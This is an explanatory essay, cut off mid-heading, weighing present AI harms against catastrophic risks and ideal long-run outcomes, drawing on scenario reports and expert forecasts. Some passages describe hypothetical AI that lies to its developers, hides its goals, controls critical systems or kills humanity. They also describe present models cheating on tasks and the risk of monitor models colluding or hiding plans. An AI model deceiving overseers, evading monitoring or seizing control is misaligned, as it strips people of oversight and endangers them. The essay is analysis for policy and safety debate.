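# Near-Term Goals for AI: Stopping Present Harms or Pursuing Ideal Long-Run Outcomes

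## Present harms, future catastrophes and ideal outcomes

People who want artificial intelligence (AI) to go well disagree about what to aim for over the next ten years. Some think the realistic goal is to stop the harms AI already causes. Others think this aims too low, because choices that governments and companies make now may determine how good the long-run future can be. The disagreement involves both forecasting and old questions in political philosophy, and it affects how people allocate money and staff.

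Suppose a national regulator can hire twelve people. It could assign them to deepfake abuse, where they would trace fake sexual images of real people, press websites to remove them and give evidence to prosecutors. Or it could have them prepare for AI far more capable than today's by testing new models before release and planning what to do if a developer loses control of one. The deepfake unit would hear from victims in its first week. The preparedness team might work for ten years without visible results, and an outsider could not easily tell whether it had prevented a disaster or whether none would have happened anyway.

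This is a choice between now and later. But both options are ways of preventing something bad, and nobody in the example has suggested using the twelve posts to bring about something good. Timing is one distinction, and preventing bad versus achieving good is another. Crossing them gives four aims:

| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| **Preventing bad** | *Stop present harms:* get fake sexual images taken down and their makers prosecuted | *Prevent future catastrophes:* test new models for the ability to help build a biological weapon or to evade human control |
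| **Achieving good** | *Spread present benefits:* bring AI tools for diagnosis or crop advice to places short of doctors and agronomists | *Reach ideal outcomes:* work out how people should share the wealth and power that far more capable AI may bring, before a few of them settle it alone |

A present harm is damage or wrong that AI systems already in use are doing to identifiable people or groups. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event on the scale of mass death or civilizational damage. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of what humanity could achieve. An ideal long-run outcome is a future close to the best achievable, which requires much more than avoiding disasters.

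The debate between AI companies and their critics gives the least attention to spreading AI's present benefits, yet many governments put this first. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies from thirteen countries. They rated the emphasis on development as high in every strategy, while their ratings for safety ranged from low to high. Their epigraph quotes Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". Iluobe and Selvan think these governments pay too little attention to safety, but they document a real ranking of priorities that a two-sided debate leaves out.

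"Present harms versus the long run" can therefore mean two different contrasts. In one, both sides want to prevent harm but disagree about whether to start with harms happening now or ones that may happen later. In the other, one side wants to stop harms and the other wants to steer towards the best future available. Arguments that work in one contrast often fail in the other. Extinction would be the largest harm of all, which is a serious reply to someone who would give all twelve posts to the deepfake unit, but it doesn't support designing an ideal society. The claim that people will never agree on what an ideal society looks like is a serious objection to aiming at one, but not to preventing extinction.

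Participants in this debate often merge preventing future catastrophes with pursuing ideal outcomes. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) warned against distraction by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", dismissing two quite different aims in one phrase. The aims do share supporters. Longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority (in its strong form, the most important one), gives people reason to care about both. The definition of existential risk also blurs the distinction, because a comfortable world that had permanently lost the chance to become much better could count as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody had died. But the aims are still distinct. People can object to extinction without accepting longtermism, because extinction in the 2030s would kill everyone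 alive at the time.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" bundle together

The distinction between near-term and long-term issues is also unclear, because the labels combine several questions. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) examined how researchers on AI and society used these labels and found four separate questions, each a matter of degree. The first is capability, or whether the work deals with today's AI systems or far more advanced ones. The second is impact, or whether the effects on society come immediately or much later. The third is certainty, or how well anyone understands the problem. The fourth is extremity, or whether to consider effects of every size or mainly the very large ones.

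Writers switch between these questions without noticing. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a guide to AI policy work that defines near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mostly once AI is much more advanced. The long-lasting effects of present systems don't clearly fit either category. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from algorithms already in use could lead to irreversible inequality, and how data-hungry applications will affect privacy norms over time. The same difficulty arises in the deepfake unit, since a fake image can injure someone this week, while public trust in video, once lost, might take a generation to recover.

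The bundling also leads people to rebut arguments their opponents didn't make. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to rebut the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence by citing survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on when such AI would arrive. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

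The AI researcher Andrew Ng was also making a point about usefulness when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a remark that has been much repeated. Prunkl and Whittlestone see a tension that may explain much of the divide, which is that the most extreme possibilities tend to be the least certain. People who prefer to work on more certain problems will therefore choose different work from those who want the highest stakes, even if they agree on every fact.

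AI at the far end of the capability scale is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats skilled people at most mental work. Definitions vary, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) use a stricter one, describing AGI as competitive with humanity's best at almost any task.

In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone described "long-term" issues as tending to arise far in the future, but that description is now dated. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. That outcome is extreme, uncertain and dependent on capabilities beyond today's,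 yet he thinks it could happen within the span of a ten-year plan. "Later" in the table above therefore means "not yet happening", not necessarily "far off".

Prunkl and Whittlestone also distinguished disagreements about values, such as whether people owe more to those alive today than to future generations, from disagreements about how the world works. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out which kind dominates. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into five types of premise: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and in 82% of the pairs the conclusions were incompatible. The clashes came mostly from forecasts and causal claims, and rarely from current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist,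 and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about such things as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether humanity could recover from a failure. Definitions and values mattered much more in disagreements about AI and human relationships.

This gives some reason to think that evidence could change people's minds about catastrophes, though guests on one podcast are an odd sample, and whether people are optimistic or pessimistic about AI is a separate question from what they would prioritize. Whether to aim at an ideal future seems more like a question of values, so evidence may change fewer minds about it.

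### Goals, measures and priorities

People can also confuse goals, measures of success and priorities, whatever the timescale. A *goal* is a state of affairs that someone tries to bring about. A *measure of success* is a test of how well things have gone by a set date. A *priority* is a rule for deciding which of two goals gets the resources that both need. "Success means halting present harms" could express any of the three.

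The regulator can easily aim to prevent both deepfake abuse and catastrophe, but it is harder to choose a measure of success that will show results within ten years. For deepfake abuse, the regulator could count victims or track how many hours images stay online. The absence of a catastrophe is a poor measure. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe over the decade is 10% if nobody prepares, and good preparation halves it. The chance of a decade without catastrophe is then 95% with the team and 90% without it, so such a decade would be very weak evidence that the team had any effect. Nobody will be able to tell in 2036 whether humanity is on course for an ideal future.

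The regulator therefore has a decent reason to judge its work this decade by whether it stops present harms, even if it assigns eight of its twelve posts to preparedness. It would be choosing that measure because the results are observable, which doesn't imply that present harms matter most. A hospital similarly reports waiting times every year while keeping beds free for an epidemic.

In practice, maintaining the separation takes some effort. Staff who are judged on one number work to improve it, and when budgets are tight, the team whose results nobody can see is the easiest to cut. To guard against this, a regulator could add cruder measures of preparation, such as how many new models it tested before release or whether it had ever rehearsed its emergency plan.

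Few people who say "present harms first" specify how strong a priority they mean. The phrase may mean only that present harms should decide cases that are otherwise close, or it may mean that reducing them deserves most of the budget. In its strongest form, it means lexical priority, under which any reduction in present harm, however small, takes precedence over any reduction in catastrophic risk, however large.

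### From the pause letter to September 2026

The two camps were already hostile when Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote, but open letters brought their dispute to a wide public. On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Among the research it cited was a paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others. Three days later these three and a fourth co-author replied that the letter ignored exploited workers, mass data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power, and they called longtermism a "dangerous ideology". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted Mitchell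 as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The Future of Life Institute replied that present harms also deserved work and that present and future risks were "not mutually exclusive challenges", but it did not say which should take priority. In May, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that the harms people already felt also needed addressing, but neither text ranked extinction against those harms.

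By 2026 many of the warnings came from inside the companies. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger replied with his estimate and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, reported that the post had more than 150 million views within two days and complained that Coxon had offered regulators nothing specific to act on. In the same weeks, the heads of OpenAI and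 Anthropic, along with Elon Musk, urged a slowdown. Critics gave much the same answer as in 2023. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argued that AI was already doing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk a "highly convenient" way to avoid known harms. In October Gebru made the same case in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), calling the claims of existential risk overblown and accusing technology leaders of lobbying to regulate themselves.

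## What experts describe as the best and worst plausible decade

Stopping present harms is a modest or an ambitious aim depending on what else the decade could bring. Many experts have described good and bad versions of the decade, but few state how unlikely an outcome must be before they leave it out, or what they are comparing it with. Both choices can change how ambitious the aim seems.

### Cut-offs and baselines

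The best plausible outcome is the best one that still has at least some stated minimum probability. The worst plausible outcome is the worst one that clears the same bar. Suppose a forecaster sorts the possible states of the world in 2036 into seven groups and gives each a probability (the numbers are invented):

| The world in 2036 | Chance | This or better | This or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance: cures for most diseases, great wealth | 4% | 4% | 100% |
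| Steady improvement: better services, rising wages | 16% | 20% | 96% |
| Harms contained: few gains, but little damage | 25% | 45% | 80% |
| Muddle: harms and benefits both grow | 37% | 82% | 55% |
| Slow decline through unrepaired harms | 12% | 94% | 18% |
| Lock-in of concentrated power | 4% | 98% | 6% |
| Sudden catastrophe | 2% | 100% | 2% |

With a cut-off of 10%, her best plausible outcome is steady improvement, because there is a 20% chance of that or something better and only a 4% chance of abundance. Her worst is slow decline. If she lowers the cut-off to 1%, the best becomes abundance and the worst becomes sudden catastrophe, although she hasn't changed her mind about a single probability. (She has to use the cumulative columns. Otherwise anyone could make abundance implausible by dividing it into ten varieties with a 0.4% chance each.)

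A more pessimistic forecaster might give abundance a 1% chance and steady improvement 6%. If she ignores outcomes with less than a 10% chance, the best she can hope for is that harms are contained. If she lowers the cut-off to 5%, she can hope for steady improvement. So "stopping present harms is the best we can realistically hope for" may be a claim about how likely better outcomes are, or about how likely an outcome must be to deserve attention.

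The right cut-off depends on the purpose. Engineers design dams for floods with less than a 1% chance of happening in any year, but someone planning a picnic can ignore a 1% chance of rain. There is a decent case for a lower cut-off for bad outcomes than for good ones, since ignoring a 2% chance of mass death is usually a worse mistake than ignoring a 4% chance of abundance. Someone who thinks choices made this decade could greatly raise that 4% will disagree. The order of the rows is also a value judgement, and people could reasonably swap lock-in and slow decline.

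The baseline matters as much. Suppose fake sexual images harm 100 people in a town this year and would harm 300 a year by 2036 if nobody acted, but a regulator holds the number to 150. That is 50% more than today, but half of what it would have been without the regulator.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five scenarios for civil servants to test policies against. Each is scored from 1 to 5 for capability, access to models, security, adoption, job displacement and international cooperation. The scores are relative to today and to what could happen by 2030, so a 1 for capability still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. A 5 for security still allows some malicious use, because GO-Science thinks it is impossible to prevent completely. GO-Science gave no probabilities. It assumed no intervention by the UK government,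 and notes that the right intervention could improve on even the most attractive scenario.

### Hopes and fears in 2023 and 2026

In early 2023, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technologists, academics and other experts for the best and worst changes they expected in digital life by 2035. They received 305 written responses from a non-random sample. The exercise is now mainly of historical interest. Many of the hopes featured in Pew's *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes* are for better versions of familiar services. Henning Schulzrinne, a computer scientist, expected near-universal fast home internet in the United States and much of Europe, and an end to passwords. Harold Feld, of the campaign group Public Knowledge, imagined first responders treating patients under a distant doctor's guidance while drones delivered antibiotics. Mark Schaefer, who teaches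 business, made one of the bolder predictions, that lifespans would rise by 10% in countries with socialized health care.

The experts' fears varied more than their hopes. Larry Lannom, of the Corporation for National Research Initiatives, listed new pathogens and autonomous weapons, but thought the loss of trust at every level of society was a more insidious danger. The writer Jon Lebkowsky feared that people would overestimate what AI could safely do alone and create "catastrophic failure points", but was not worried about an all-powerful malignant AI.

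Elon University surveyed experts again between December 2025 and February 2026, this time about how well people would cope with AI. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports that 386 experts answered at least one question, out of more than 4,000 invited. Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and society within ten years, and 56% thought that once it did, AI would influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. A third (33%) expected people to feel more satisfaction than dissatisfaction with this, 31% expected the reverse, and 33% expected equal amounts of each.

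Experts most feared a loss of human agency, as AI systems quietly narrow the choices people see in hiring, loans, health care and law. They also feared that the shared sense of reality would collapse, that people would lose income and identity as jobs disappear, and that people would habitually trust any machine that sounds confident. Hopeful experts described people and AI achieving far more together than either could alone, bringing new prosperity and solving old problems.

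Most of these fears concern gradual damage, partly because people asked about human resilience naturally write about adapting rather than extinction. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, so the percentages describe only the respondents, not experts in general. Still, the replies show that a group of informed people can imagine a very bad decade without any single disaster.

### Best cases

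Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written the most detailed account of abundance. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) assumes that "powerful AI" arrives and asks what could happen in the following five to ten years "if everything goes right". Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

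Amodei's argument is strongest on biology. He estimates that major discoveries, usually new tools such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, come about once a year and drive more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make them, often repeatedly and often years later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that talent is the bottleneck, and that a vast supply of artificial talent could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. He doubts that a hundredfold increase is possible, because cells take time to grow and experiments have to be done in sequence. A tenfold increase would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He expects this to bring far more than Schaefer's 10%: the prevention or treatment of nearly all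 natural infectious diseases, cuts of 95% or more in cancer deaths, cures for most mental illness and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan.

A reader can accept that powerful AI is coming and still doubt the results Amodei predicts. Progress in biology may be limited less by a lack of ideas than by the need for good data and long trials, and Amodei grants that data and trials will both slow things down. He also grants that wiping out infectious disease everywhere, rather than only in some places, depends on poverty and inequality. He counts the years in his forecast from the arrival of powerful AI. Under the timeline he called aggressive in October 2024, the full list would come true between about 2031 and 2036. If powerful AI didn't arrive until 2034, most of the list would fall outside the coming decade.

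Other writers who describe abundance tend to add a caveat about power. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, has two endings. In the hopeful one, the United States slows down, brings in outside researchers and builds a superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at almost everything) that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. The committee happens to use its power largely for the world's good, and rapid growth follows. The forecasters wrote the disastrous ending first and added this one to show a more hopeful outcome, not as a recommendation. In July 2026, the group instead proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026).

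*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has five scenarios with two endings each. In one ending, "licensed utopia", a treaty allows only licensed companies to build the most advanced systems and taxes them at 25% to benefit the treaty's members. World economic growth reaches 7% a year, but people worry about the power of the few licensees. In another, "the cognitive revolution", self-improving AI brings double-digit growth, and most countries adopt a universal basic income. People are healthier and safer than ever, but many withdraw from civic life because they can no longer follow what is going on. In the end, humanity slows down to decide what future it wants. This is close to what the philosopher William MacAskill calls viatopia, a state of society on track for a near-best future.

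Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with ties to both OpenAI and Harvard, would reject at least the committee as a good outcome. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he writes that a future controlled by AI or by a small unelected group is not a good one, even if everybody is well off. The same outcome can therefore rank at the top for someone who counts health and income and near the bottom for someone who counts self-government.

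Some experts describe a more modest decade of steady improvement. In GO-Science's "Augmented Growth", AI can do most of what a remote worker does by 2030, but law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment stays stable, real wages grow as they did in the 2000s, health care improves and allied countries agree on safety standards. GO-Science thinks the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s. Some lower-skilled jobs become more demanding and less rewarding, and many workers can't do their jobs when the systems fail. GO-Science added this scenario to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, because its 2023 scenarios didn't cover these themes. CFG's "agent economy" is a harsher version, in which growth rises modestly, much of the white-collar workforce struggles, and European and open models give people an alternative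 to the dominant American firms.

In GO-Science's "Slow Burn" scenario, an example of harms being contained, AI progress slows after 2028. Organizations use AI widely but give it little autonomy, so it adds little to growth and displaces few workers outside certain roles and sectors. Defences generally keep pace with cyberattacks. In CFG's counterpart, "a bright winter", investors lose faith, AI companies collapse, and the slower pace of progress gives most people time to adapt to cheap and useful tools.

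The harms in Slow Burn are only partly contained, though. GO-Science gives it 4 out of 5 for security, but the defences mostly contain attacks and malfunctions. Fake videos and images still routinely create false stories about major events, and hostile states send AI agents to argue with voters before elections. Many young people depend on AI companions for friendship and romance, and workers who lose their jobs often take large pay cuts. Someone who wants AI to stop injuring identifiable people by 2036 would count much of Slow Burn as failure.

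### Worst cases

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American developer keeps racing against China despite evidence that its AI has been lying to it. The government deploys the AI throughout the military and builds robots on its advice. Once there are enough robots, the AI releases a bioweapon that kills everyone. CFG's "loss of control" also reaches its turning point in a single day, when drones assassinate dozens of political and business leaders in 2032. Here, some humans survive in comfortable enclaves, but their population falls to 220 million by 2196. In "hot war", a battle over Taiwan escalates because automated systems retaliate within seconds.

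Leading figures at AI developers disagree with the most pessimistic argument, that training an AI to achieve many different goals will inevitably teach it to seek power because power helps with all of them. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), objects that this assumes an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, while real models pick up a mixture of humanlike motives from their training data. But he thinks this mixture is itself dangerous. Some of a model's odd behaviours will be persistent and some will be destructive, and in a very capable system that combination could threaten humanity without any general drive for power. He also worries about terrorists using AI to kill on a huge scale.

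Barak is more reassured by how present models fail. When a model cheats, it usually does something related to the task, such as satisfying the letter of the instructions, rather than secretly pursuing an unrelated plan. If that continues, developers can use some models to monitor others without fearing that they will all collude. He admits that it may not continue, and that models good enough at hiding such plans would be hard to catch. He expects misalignment (the gap between what people intend and what a system pursues) to shrink or grow, rather than stay level, as AI helps build its successors.

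Power could become permanently concentrated even if AI works exactly as its owners wish. Barak describes an economic route, in which AI removes the value of most people's labour and its owners become a permanent upper class. Many economists are sceptical of this, and Barak thinks voters would not tolerate it while they still had a democracy. He worries more about a political route. A government that wants to go after its opponents needs officials to carry out its orders, and officials can leak, refuse or resign, whereas AI systems might do none of these things. Courts and legislatures have also been slower than the executive to adapt to AI, which weakens them as a check.

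Power can become concentrated without being locked in. In CFG's "silicon blackmail", a handful of American firms become so indispensable that they can threaten to leave Europe when it regulates them. That would be a bad decade, but Europe could in principle build its own systems, as its governments promise to do in the story. In GO-Science's similar "Transformation Economy", two American companies supply most of the world, unemployment in Britain rises to recession levels, and only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs. Over the 2030s, that could harden into an economy split between a small elite that owns assets and a majority in insecure jobs. Whether such a split counts as a lock-in depends on whether elections and competition law still work.

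Barak uses the term "hot mess" for a slow decline with no villain or decisive moment, and he guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, this is how it will happen. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest clients. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and restricts new models to the developers' own research and to national security. China begins a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. That could start a war, so slow decline may also lead to sudden catastrophe. Many of the fears in Elon University's canvassing also involve slow decline, as does CFG's "decentralised mayhem", in which hackers remove the safeguards from a freely downloadable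 model and years of fraud, ransomware and disinformation follow.

Reducing the risk of one of these worst cases can increase the risk of another. Restricting access to powerful models makes terrorism harder but leaves power with whoever still has access, while making the models widely available spreads power but makes terrorism easier. GO-Science's scores show the same trade-off. Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete and anyone can download capable models, gets 5 for access and 2 for security, while Transformation Economy gets 1 and 4. These scores are the scenario writers' assumptions, not measurements, and GO-Science doesn't treat the trade-off as unavoidable, since Augmented Growth gets 3 for access and 5 for security.

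How bad a scenario looks also depends on the year it ends. In GO-Science's most dangerous future, "Take-Off", economic growth in 2030 resembles the post-war boom, but unemployment is above recession levels. The AI has concealed goals and controls critical systems, but it has not yet attacked anyone. Devastating harms appear as a possibility in the outlook to 2040. The first half of the decade would therefore look quite successful if judged by economic growth or the number of deaths.

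Amodei thinks the odds of a good outcome are good if people act decisively and carefully, and Barak thinks a good outcome is more likely than not. Both work, or have worked, for companies that sell AI, and Amodei says that AI companies risk sounding like propagandists when they talk about its benefits. Agreement among the scenarios is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent, because two members of the AI Futures Project advised CFG, and Barak takes his picture of the golden age from Amodei.

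### When containing harms looks like the most to hope for

Most of the scenarios fit into a grid of how fast AI improves and how well governments and other institutions respond:

| | Institutions keep up | Institutions fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress slows** | Slow Burn; a bright winter | Open Frontier; decentralised mayhem |
| **Progress continues** | Augmented Growth; the agent economy | Transformation Economy; silicon blackmail |
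| **Progress takes off** | Licensed utopia; the slowdown in *AI 2027* | Take-Off; loss of control; the race in *AI 2027* |

(CFG's cognitive revolution doesn't fit. Institutions fall behind in it, and things go well largely because the most powerful AI systems happen to be benign.)

Containing harms is the best result only in Slow Burn, the top left corner, partly because slow progress rules out abundance within the decade. Public opposition, legal liability and unreliable systems also stop organizations from giving AI much freedom, so it can neither do great damage nor raise growth by much. In Open Frontier, the top right corner, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but attackers generally outpace defenders, so slow progress alone is not enough to contain harms.

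The assumption about institutions is odd because it requires them to be good enough to contain the damage but not good enough to turn AI into better hospitals or higher wages. Regulators, courts and international standards help with both, and in Augmented Growth they achieve both. The pessimist's best reply is that restricting AI is easier than putting it to good use. A government can ban a use of AI in a week, while reorganizing a health service around it takes years and the cooperation of thousands of people. That seems right for some harms. It is less convincing for fraud or fake sexual images, because enforcing a ban on those is harder than passing it and takes the same patient work as improving a hospital.

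The good outcomes in the left column also tend to depend on institutions learning from accidents. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents come before the safety standards, and in CFG's story a rogue AI steals about $140,000 before governments take the problem seriously. In Pew's 2023 canvassing, the policy scholar Richard Barke also expected that reform would need a scandal with clearly identifiable victims, and he doubted that even then it could keep up with the technology. If reform can't keep up, the outcomes in the left column are less likely than they appear.

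AI has progressed faster than CFG's plateau scenario assumed. In that scenario, the plateau was to be visible by late 2026, with models that "still fumble basic reasoning tasks". GO-Science cites figures from the research group METR showing that the length of software task leading models could complete about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. By July, according to Barak, an OpenAI model had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. GO-Science's own slowdown comes after 2028, so it is still possible, but even Slow Burn includes systems that write nearly all code and beat experts in cybersecurity.

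If progress doesn't slow, a decade of "harms contained" would require more than keeping today's problems under control. The list of harms would grow every year and come to include attacks and losses of control that have not happened yet, so a regulator that wanted only to contain them would have to prepare for systems that don't exist yet.

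## How likely experts think these outcomes are

GO-Science gave no probabilities for its scenarios, so nobody can apply a cut-off to them. Two large expert panels have estimated the probabilities of good and bad outcomes since 2025, and they differ widely on how likely a catastrophe is.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since the summer of 2025. Every month it asks AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists for forecasts. It asks the same questions of members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. For many questions, panellists give one forecast assuming that AI progresses slowly until 2030 and another assuming that it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid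 scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

### Harm and benefit under slow and rapid progress

From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel answered its ninth round of questions, which were about harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%.

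The experts gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying these figures by the 62% chance that it happens gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035 and 15% by 2031. With a 10% cut-off for plausibility, the worst plausible decade includes at least one AI disaster of this size. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

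Fifty deaths is the toll of a bad rail crash. The institute also asked about a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI progresses, as did the forecasts for several other harms and benefits:

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
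|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

If "plausible" means at least a 10% chance, an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity isn't plausible before 2050, even with rapid progress, but it is plausible by 2030 if the cut-off is 1%. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one this large occurred.

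The cybercrime forecasts concern a harm that already exists. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, more than double the 2022 figure. The experts expect losses to more than double again by 2031 even if AI progresses slowly, and to more than triple if it progresses rapidly. AI isn't involved in all of this crime, but many respondents thought deepfakes and personalized deception would drive much of the growth.

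If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay at about two.

The tenth round, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the panel expected large gains in health and income but almost none in life satisfaction. The average life satisfaction rating worldwide is now 5.44 out of 10, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI progresses. With rapid progress, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% in recent decades.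 Developing economies would grow by about 6%, close to their pace in the 2000s, and some respondents feared that robots would take the factory jobs through which poor countries have usually become richer.

The LEAP panel's health forecasts are far more modest than Amodei's doubled lifespan. If AI matches the best humans by 2030, the experts expect Americans to live 16 years longer by 2100. Many doubted that new treatments would do much in the near term against diseases like tuberculosis and malaria, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high. Most of the forecasts are for 2050 or later, so they give little idea of the best plausible outcome for the next ten years.

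In a rough calculation, a small chance of catastrophe outweighs these benefits. The median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is four percentage points higher under rapid progress. At 800 million deaths per catastrophe, that adds 32 million expected deaths. If the number of lives saved from the three diseases grows steadily from zero in 2030 to 1.15 million a year in 2050, the total saved is about 12 million. The calculation leaves out every other benefit and relies on a difference between two medians that nobody can check. If the true difference were one percentage point, the expected deaths would fall to 8 million, fewer than the lives saved.

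The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in an earlier round, from 20 April to 11 May, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Most experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships, and the public agreed. The panel therefore expects AI to do more good than harm, even though it thinks a major AI disaster is more likely than not. These views are compatible, because a technology can cause disasters and still do more good than harm, as cars and aeroplanes have.

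### A badly worded question

The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. An early LEAP report presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance that the world in 2030 would look most like the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted this problem, and the pseudonymous writer titotal explained it in detail.

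The chance of rapid progress can differ from the share of panellists expected to choose "rapid", which is what the institute asked forecasters to estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best answer to the institute's question is then 36% (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). At least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question, so nobody can be sure what the average of 23% measures.

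The institute corrected its report. Its researchers defended the format, saying they will be able to count the votes in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". They added that several pieces of evidence supported each main finding, and titotal accepted that the error didn't undermine the rest. LEAP still uses the format when it asks about AGI, with panellists forecasting when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

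Bouchard also objected that the "slow" scenario isn't slow. It includes household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, and Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching that scenario's level by then at well under one in a thousand. That estimate looks far too low after the progress of 2026, at least for software. But if the slow scenario does describe fairly fast progress, it may have led panellists to forecast faster progress, and the "slow" column in the table above wouldn't describe a world in which AI stalls.

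### Familiar and extreme risks on one scale

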